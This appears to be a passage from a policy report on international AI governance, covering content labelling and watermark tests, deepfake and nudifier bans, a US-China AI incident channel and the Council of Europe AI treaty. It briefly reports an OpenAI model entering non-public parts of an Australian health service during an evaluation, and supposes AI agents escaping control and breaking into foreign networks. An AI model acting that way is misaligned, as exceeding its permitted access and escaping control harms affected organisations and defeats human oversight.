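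The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, before the network existed, so their cooperation is harder to credit to it. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later network exercise. It has still contributed tools and methods. The hacking tests used American code, and the 2026 guidance refers evaluators to a joint American and British paper on analysing test logs.

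There is little evidence so far that the network has shaped formal standards or laws. Its guidance builds on a document from the American standards agency NIST, so in that case a national body influenced the network. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which fits the guidance well, but the code came out a year earlier. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris call offers a more direct route to influence, since Canada and France belong to both groups.

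## Labelling AI-generated content and outlawing sexual deepfakes

The agreements covered so far mostly address what a frontier model might do. Governments have also pursued two goals concerning what generative AI already produces every day. They want to label AI-generated images, sound and video so that people can recognise them, and to ban AI-made sexual images of children and of people who did not consent. Both goals deal with deepfakes, which are realistic generated or altered content that a viewer could mistake for genuine.

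The G7 code asked companies to mark their output where technically feasible. China, the EU and California have since made marking a legal duty.

### Signed data, invisible watermarks and detectors

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes the leading standard for provenance data, information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all announced plans to use the standard, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the technical details, which come down to this:

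1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of statements about the file, called a manifest. One statement might be that an AI model produced the image.
2. The software ties the manifest to that exact file and signs it with a cryptographic key.
3. Other software can check the signature. If someone has altered the image or the statements without signing again, the check fails.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that a valid manifest shows a file's history, not whether the picture is truthful. A photographer can stage a scene and sign it properly. A bigger weakness is that anyone can remove a manifest, for instance by taking a screenshot. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter removal only by treating unsigned content as suspicious, which would require signatures on genuine photos too. Most genuine photos currently have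 no manifest, so a missing one proves very little.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to change the pixels very slightly and another to detect the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that the watermark was detected in all unedited images and in 99.59% of cases across a range of edits. That is an excellent result, although Google chose the edits and ran the tests.

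Watermarks work less well in text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, rates one well-known method as fragile under paraphrasing and notes that SynthID needs long passages. It also warns that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who can see the system's inner workings. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since users who run their own copy can often turn watermarking off.

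Most people also need a detector to read an invisible watermark. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that offer AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had none. Of the other six companies, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

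### One image from ChatGPT to TikTok

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested what happens to these marks on social networks. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and posted the 17 resulting files on Instagram, TikTok, X and, for videos, YouTube. The image from ChatGPT shows where marks get lost:

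1. **Generation.** The file had ordinary AI metadata, a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark, but no visible sign that it was AI-generated.
2. **Upload.** Within 24 hours Instagram and X had labelled the image. TikTok had not, although it lists C2PA data among its detection methods.
3. **Download.** The networks stripped most metadata and manifests from the files they processed. Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still find their signals in downloaded copies.
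4. **Reposting.** If a user posts such a copy on another network that checks only metadata, that network will find nothing. TikTok usually adds a new manifest to files it labels, but it had not labelled this one.

The networks labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Eighteen of the 23 they missed had machine-readable marks, so better marking by the generators would not have fixed most of the failures.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) traced similar failures in March to differences in how companies record and read AI labels. Meta recorded AI use in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI recorded it in C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the standard. Instagram apparently read only the ordinary field, and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest could read the ordinary field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry,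 recommended that generators use both methods.

| Test | Items posted | Networks | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 | The same five | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 61%, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

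Labelling has probably improved since Indicator's first audit. The tests used different generators and networks, so the overall rates are not strictly comparable, but Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss. In March, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

These tests were also easy, because nobody tried to hide that the content was AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 existing posts, most of them found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among the posts from those searches, and only 14 had a label from the platform. With so few cases, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. They counted only posts with clear signs of AI generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

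Still, outsiders can check compliance with this goal unusually well. A few researchers used ordinary accounts to measure how four large companies behave, without needing an inspector or anyone's permission. They would have no comparable way to check how well a developer protects its model weights.

### What China, the EU and California require

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. AI providers must add a visible label and a hidden one. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that the hidden label goes into the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting or forging labels, or offering tools to do so.

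Chinese platforms must check for these labels. They sort AI content into three groups, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*. Content is "confirmed" if it has a hidden label, "possible" if a user reports it as AI-generated, and "suspected" if the platform finds only other traces of AI. The platform then adds its own metadata. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, told creators to declare their use of AI and said it would use technical tools to find undeclared AI content, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). In April 2026 the regulator ordered three ByteDance services to comply, according to Claw Times (2026), citing Reuters. There is no good public measurement of how many posts Chinese platforms label correctly.

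In the EU, companies that provide AI systems must mark all generated content in a form that software can read. Organisations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but legislators gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay until February 2027. Providers that fail to mark their output face the same maximum fine as those that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

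A voluntary code, separate from the EU code on general-purpose models, lets companies show that they comply. According to IPTC (2026), its main demands are that providers should use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer the public a free way to detect their content. By 2 February 2027 they should also make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each company's tool in turn. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the requirements for signed metadata.

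By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that section, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the code on general-purpose models. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney or ByteDance.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | August 2026; December 2026 for marks from existing systems | August 2026 |
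| Visible label | Providers add one | Organisations that use AI add one to deepfakes and some text | Large providers offer users one |
| Hidden mark | Metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number | Any effective machine-readable mark; the code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Data on the provider, system and time of creation |
| Social networks | Check for marks, label posts and add metadata | No direct duty to label; the largest must reduce serious risks, and labelling is one suggested method | Detect and show provenance data from January 2027 |

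China has the strictest rules for social networks, where many of the marks disappeared in the September test. The EU's AI Act leaves a gap on these networks, because it also exempts people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity. The Commission can press large networks to act through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but that law does not specify what a label should look like or how many fakes a network must catch.

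### Would one label satisfy every regime?

A file labelled for one market does not automatically comply in another. An image with only a C2PA manifest and a watermark could comply with the EU code but would lack the visible label and specific metadata that China requires. A file that meets China's minimum might have neither a cryptographic signature nor a watermark. Its provider could try to convince European regulators that the marking is sufficient, but could not rely on the code to do so.

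In the September test, content from Kling AI, a Chinese video and image generator, had metadata and a visible watermark but no C2PA manifest. The four networks labelled one of the seven Kling uploads.

A developer can put all the required marks into one file, since the rules do not contradict each other, but it would be much simpler if regulators accepted the same format. International standards bodies have started to work on this: ISO and the IEC have published JPEG Trust, which builds on C2PA's work, and ISO has begun turning C2PA's specification into an ISO standard. Even with a shared technical standard, a Chinese regulator would not have to accept a European label unless governments agreed to recognise each other's marks, and they have not done so.

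California and the EU are closest to a common approach. The chairs of the EU working group on marking said that California's law "played an instrumental role" in defining their rules, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The statement appeared in publicity for the law, so it may slightly overstate the law's influence. Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026) describes the two laws as independent. Both accounts can be right, because the EU adopted the AI Act before California passed its law but finished the code on marking almost two years after California's law passed.

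### What states have agreed on sexual images

Governments already had treaties on child sexual abuse material to build on. In 2000 the UN adopted a protocol on the sale and sexual exploitation of children that covers any representation, by whatever means, of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. More than 170 states have joined it. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention also covers realistic images of a child who may not exist, although states can opt out of that part.

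The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, extends this approach. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. Parties must make it a crime to produce, share or possess child sexual abuse material, but they can limit the offence to images of an existing child, which could exclude images of fully invented children.

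The convention gives adults weaker protection against deepfakes. It requires states to outlaw sharing an intimate image without consent, but it defines such an image as a recording of something that was private at the time. A fake nude is not a recording of a private scene, so a defendant could argue that the definition does not cover it. The convention also does not require states to outlaw making such images. States can go further in their own laws, and many have.

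In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that 31 states ban deepfakes of minors and 22 ban sexual deepfakes. An EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

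Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, but the Grok scandal drew attention to the company that supplies the tool. Around the start of January 2026, X users used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in ordinary photographs and to make sexualised images of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, California's attorney general opened one into xAI, and the European Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. X first restricted the feature to paying users and then tightened its rules on editing pictures of real people. The governments reacted within weeks, but mostly separately and under their own laws.

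The EU then went further. Its legislators were already negotiating changes to the AI Act, and they added a ban on "nudifier" systems that the Commission had not proposed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids a company to put an AI system on the market in two situations:

- The company intends the system to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
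- The company does not intend this, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second rule matters most for general-purpose image generators. A company cannot blame its users if a slightly reworded request gets past its filters every time, but a single failure does not break the rule if the safeguards were reasonable. The regulation also bans deliberately using any AI system to make the prohibited images. It does not cover cartoons or images made with the depicted person's explicit consent.

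The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That afternoon nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but small websites abroad will be harder to fine than X. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. This approach is probably more promising, because the sites need app stores and advertising to find customers.

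### Why governments agreed more easily

Almost nobody defends sexual deepfakes in public. Governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control can still agree that a classmate should not be able to make a fake nude of a 14-year-old. The harm is also already happening. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported a more than 260-fold rise in AI-made child sexual abuse videos in 2025, according to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*. The charity found 3,440 such videos that year, up from 13 the year before, so the rise is steep partly because the starting number was low.

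Police, courts and definitions of the main offences already existed, so legislators could often add AI-made images to an existing crime. A ban also has little effect on serious developers, who mostly did not want to sell the banned product, and no government falls behind a rival by imposing one. A limit on training larger models would be very different in both respects.

Labelling has some of the same advantages, but agreement is harder because honest people use generated images too. Film studios, advertisers and political satirists can all object to a prominent label. Governments also have different reasons for wanting to know where content came from. China's hidden labels, which contain a provider's code and a content number, help identify fakes but could also help the state trace speech it dislikes. C2PA data can raise a similar concern if it identifies the photographer.

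### Have these goals led to wider cooperation?

Labelling rules have spread, mainly between similar legal systems. The EU code borrowed from California, and Utah and Washington have adopted provenance requirements that match California's. Rival companies have also begun to share technology. In the September test, files from OpenAI and Runway carried Google's SynthID watermark. But China has built its own system, and no binding international agreement requires states to mark AI content.

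The UN convention takes much of its approach to sexual images from the Council of Europe's 2001 convention and is open to every state, so it counts as a follow-on agreement. But that line of treaties began long before generative AI. The UN convention also gives states broad powers to collect and exchange electronic evidence, and human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use these powers against critics. Protection for children probably made the treaty easier to support, which is a reason to read the other provisions of a popular agreement carefully.

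The EU's ban may be a more useful model for later AI rules because a provider's compliance depends on what users can foreseeably do with its system and how good its safeguards are. Legislators could apply the same test to AI help with biological weapons, although a dangerous answer would be much harder to recognise than a fake nude. There is little sign so far that other governments are extending the test in this way.

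Some people object that popular, visible goals like these use up attention while leaving the larger risks alone. They could cite the EU's 2026 amendments, which banned nudifiers but postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. The ban let politicians announce protection for women and children while delaying less popular rules, which may have made the package easier to vote for. But the ban did not cause the delay, which the Commission had proposed before anyone added the ban, officially because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

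This work also draws on partly different people from work on frontier risks. Prosecutors who pursue nudifier sites don't test frontier models for hacking ability. The two kinds of work are more likely to compete inside regulators such as the EU's AI Office, which has limited staff for both, and in parliaments, which have limited time for AI laws. A government that passes a deepfake law and then tells voters it has dealt with AI makes the mistake the objectors fear. Such laws should therefore not count as progress on frontier risks, but the risk of that mistake doesn't justify leaving victims without them.

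## The United States and China: from nuclear weapons to an AI incident channel

Rivalry makes it harder for countries to agree on frontier AI than on a ban on sexual deepfakes, especially for the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models. Still, the two have agreed on a few small things since 2023: a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

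### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but published no joint text and set no date for a second. American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

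Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Diplomats from that department can state China's position on chip controls but probably can't discuss how to test a model for hacking ability.

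In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments put nearly the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt about what the leaders accepted. But the sentence covers only that decision, not the warning systems that alert leaders to an attack or the software that selects targets. A president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false alarm would still have kept the promise.

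Neither side can check the other's compliance, because states closely guard the details of nuclear command. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in its 2022 nuclear review, so it gave up nothing. It gained a public commitment from China, which had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the statement as evidence that the two countries could manage particular risks while competing.

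Trump took office two months later. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration, as did the State Department post that had helped run it, according to Asia Society. The two governments held no further official talks on AI until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said more specifically that the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports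 this remark and proposes a design for a channel between the two countries for AI incidents.

The meeting took about four months to happen. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that it would be the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration. The teams met as part of trade negotiations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid and constructive.

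The AI talks had moved from the diplomats in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. This gives the AI talks some protection, because both governments want the trade talks to continue, but it also makes it easier for either side to demand a trade concession in return for progress on AI.

The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent named AI agents that escape control as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

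Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel after Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ in only a few words. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

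The United States and China disagreed more about where the talks should lead. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

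In early October, Wallstreetcn republished *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggested agreeing on risk levels, setting rules for incident notices, and letting more countries be heard on AI. Kratsios had ruled out something close to the last suggestion.

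Bessent's own list, in a speech on 10 November, included notices of serious incidents, methods for testing advanced models before release, and ways to keep human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" without defining them. The next day, Bessent said on American television that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

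### Has China confirmed the military point, and does the channel work?

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not mention military decisions, and it records what Xi called for, which may not be what the two leaders agreed. After Lima, by contrast, both governments reported the same commitment.

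Even if China confirmed the point, the two governments would still have to decide what it covers. A "major" operation presumably includes an invasion, but it may not include a single drone that chooses its own target. Separate talks on autonomous weapons have failed to settle that question.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) had reported that the American side would consult China on superintelligence during the Shenzhen summit. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round since. They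 could count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so the leaders can hardly have worked out the rules for incident notices.

The channel was probably not working by early December either. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that officials had not said who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. No one has publicly reported a test or a real notice.

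### How an incident notice could work

Elmgren and Koh offer the most detailed public design for an AI incident channel. They define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Yuyuan Tantian article is less detailed but stricter in places.

| Question | Announced by the governments | Elmgren and Koh | Yuyuan Tantian |
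|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | A "serious" incident, in Bessent's words | A sudden danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | A model that escapes or is seriously out of control, under agreed grades of risk |
| Who sends and receives it? | Not announced | The US State Department and China's foreign ministry, each with a technical agency | Not specified |
| How quickly? | Promptly, according to Bessent | Faster than existing hotlines allow | Within an agreed time limit |
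| What does it contain? | Not announced | Factual, technical information | An agreed list of information |
| What if a government stays silent? | Not announced | No penalty, because notices are voluntary | Some consequence, still to be agreed |

Suppose that criminals steal the weights of an American frontier model, the numbers that make up the trained system, and copies spread to servers in several countries. Under Elmgren and Koh's proposal, the response might go like this:

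1. The developer tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute.
2. The institute's experts decide whether the theft meets the definition. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not, and neither would a hostile act that is clearly the work of a state.
3. The State Department sends a notice to China's foreign ministry, which brings in experts from the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator.
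4. The notice follows a standard template, which the two governments could base on existing ones such as the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents.
5. Experts on both sides answer each other's technical questions.

The notice would leave out intelligence and who was to blame. But it would have to describe the model well enough for Chinese experts to recognise the danger, and explaining how the model breaks into a power grid would help attackers as well as defenders. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

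A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. The California and New York laws allow days for reporting, and the reports go to state governments. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. This seems right, since the two governments can choose contacts and write a template while they improve their own rules.

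Elmgren and Koh set a high threshold for sending a notice, as an incident from June 2026 shows. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the incident would probably not call for a notice because it required no large-scale emergency response. Australia's government also had the strongest reason to want a warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not reach it.

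Governments may not want to send notices, since sending one means admitting a failure to a rival. They have the most reason to send one when the rival would notice the damage anyway and might mistake it for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped and began breaking into Chinese networks, the US government would want China to know that nobody had ordered it. But Chinese officials would have to consider that a real attacker would say the same thing. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

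Regular meetings would help with this. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could be the most useful part. If Chinese experts could examine the evidence behind an American notice and found that the notice was honest, they would have a reason to believe the next one.

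The two IAPS proposals differ on the role of the armed forces. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. Godek and Elmgren would include military groups in the wider dialogue and adapt existing defence channels for military AI. The proposals can be combined if the civilian channel can keep working when the military groups stop meeting.

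### Unanswered hotlines and the military maritime talks

The two countries already have hotlines, but these have a poor record in crises. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the line between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The separate Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent that spreads between computer networks could do most of its damage in that time.

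Godek and Elmgren base their proposed dialogue partly on a more durable arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. American and Chinese officers meet regularly under the agreement to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It does not limit where either navy may go, and it did not prevent the 2001 collision. Officers held a special meeting on Guam that September, under the agreement, to discuss how to avoid another collision.

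Political disputes have interrupted the talks more than once. China suspended many military contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. It cancelled the maritime meetings and two other military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Officers met again in Hawaii in April 2024, and the talks continued under Trump, with meetings in Shanghai and Hawaii in 2025.

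Godek and Elmgren conclude that the two countries can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The record supports this only if "sustain" allows for long interruptions. A twenty-month gap is tolerable in a meeting that reviews past encounters but would be a serious failure in an emergency channel, particularly because a government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack when political tension is high.

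The maritime agreement led to more specific rules sixteen years later, when the two defence ministries agreed in 2014 on how to behave during encounters at sea. They use the maritime meetings to review how well the rules work. Both sides can see these encounters, but only one government may know that an AI incident has happened, so it will be harder to build up a shared record.

### Did one step lead to the next?

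The Geneva talks may have helped a little in producing the nuclear sentence that the leaders agreed on in Lima. The same American administration was in office for both meetings, and Brookings reports that the Geneva talks had focused on military uses of AI. But the leaders could have agreed on the sentence without the Geneva talks.

The link from Lima to the agreements of 2026 is weaker still. The September agreement did not reuse Lima's text, and by then the Geneva channel had closed. In Shenzhen, Xi used the phrase "human control", which echoes Lima but is common in AI policy. Sullivan's view of Lima concerns its value in 2024. He left office in January 2025, so his view is not evidence that Trump's negotiators built on Lima.

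New capabilities explain the restart better. In April 2026 Bessent praised Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding software weaknesses, as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead, according to the Miami Herald. By May the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks to fix such weaknesses, and Bessent expected similar jumps in models from Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Elmgren and Koh think Mythos's release changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier risks, and they report that it also worried Chinese specialists.

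China was concerned about AI emergencies earlier. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has since spoken of technology escaping control. Mythos therefore seems to have brought the American government closer to a concern that China already had.

Bessent also said there would probably be no talks if China were leading the race. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships cannot explain the original decision to talk, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue two months earlier.

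The steps taken in 2026 are clearly connected. The leaders promised a dialogue in May, officials held it in September, and the leaders then made it regular and added the incident channel. The September agreement counts as a follow-on to the May agreement because it turned a general promise into a named institution with a date for its next meeting. It is unlikely to have taken this form without the earlier promise. Public pressure may also have helped, since prominent people in technology and politics had increasingly called for stricter AI rules in the weeks before the Washington summit.

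### Talking while tightening chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it. In the same month, the United States signed a supply-chain pact with partner countries, although sources differ on how many joined.

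American officials see no contradiction between protecting the United States' lead in AI and holding talks with China. Bessent believes China talks only because the United States is ahead. If so, measures that protect the lead also protect the talks. He also called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems.

China has complained about the controls since Geneva, and it could demand relief from them in return for cooperating on incidents. Elmgren and Koh recognise this danger and note that China has sought concessions before in return for joining such arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other.

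The talks have so far continued despite the controls. Xi met Trump as planned and called for more coordination on AI. This is mildly encouraging, but disputes over Taiwan caused most past suspensions, and in Shenzhen Xi warned the United States to avoid "major disruptions" over it. The leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

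Abiri argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident notice helps only after something has gone wrong. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a natural place to begin. A shared requirement to test would be much harder to agree on. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance.

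## Binding agreements: the Council of Europe treaty and the call for red lines

Trump's opposition to strong rules is an even bigger obstacle to treaties than to talks with China. A government can open an incident channel without changing its laws, whereas a treaty requires changes at home and gives other states a say in whether those changes are good enough. Governments have nevertheless completed one treaty, which the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Scientists and public figures have called for a stricter one on what AI should never do.

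### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe began to study the case for a treaty in 2019, and a new committee took over in 2022 to draft one. The negotiators came from the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China did not take part, nor did Russia, which the Council had expelled in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

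Suppose a city's welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing benefit, and the office turns down an applicant. Under the Council of Europe's treaty text (2024), the government should have measures in place so that the office documents how it uses the system, gives the applicant enough information to contest the decision, and lets her complain to an authority. The government should also have assessed beforehand how such systems could affect people's rights.

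The main duties all leave governments considerable freedom:

| Subject | What each party must do | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Testing before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Remedies | Give people affected a way to contest decisions and complain | Only as far as the party's other international duties require remedies |
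| Transparency | Have rules on openness and oversight, including on identifying AI-generated content | The rules must be "adequate" for the context |
| Contact with AI | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine | "As appropriate for the context" |
| Bans | Assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium | Each party decides for itself |
| Supervision | Set up or name an independent body with enough powers and staff | The party chooses the body |

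Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. A government that already has laws on discrimination and data protection, and an ombudsman to hear complaints, could argue that it complies with much of the treaty on the day it joins.

### Companies, security agencies and unreleased models

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

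Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces declarations from three signatories, each taking a different approach. Norway will apply the principles to companies. The EU will also do so, through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. If a private bank's AI system refused someone a loan, that person's position under the treaty would therefore depend heavily on the country.

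A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, so it has no bearing on autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

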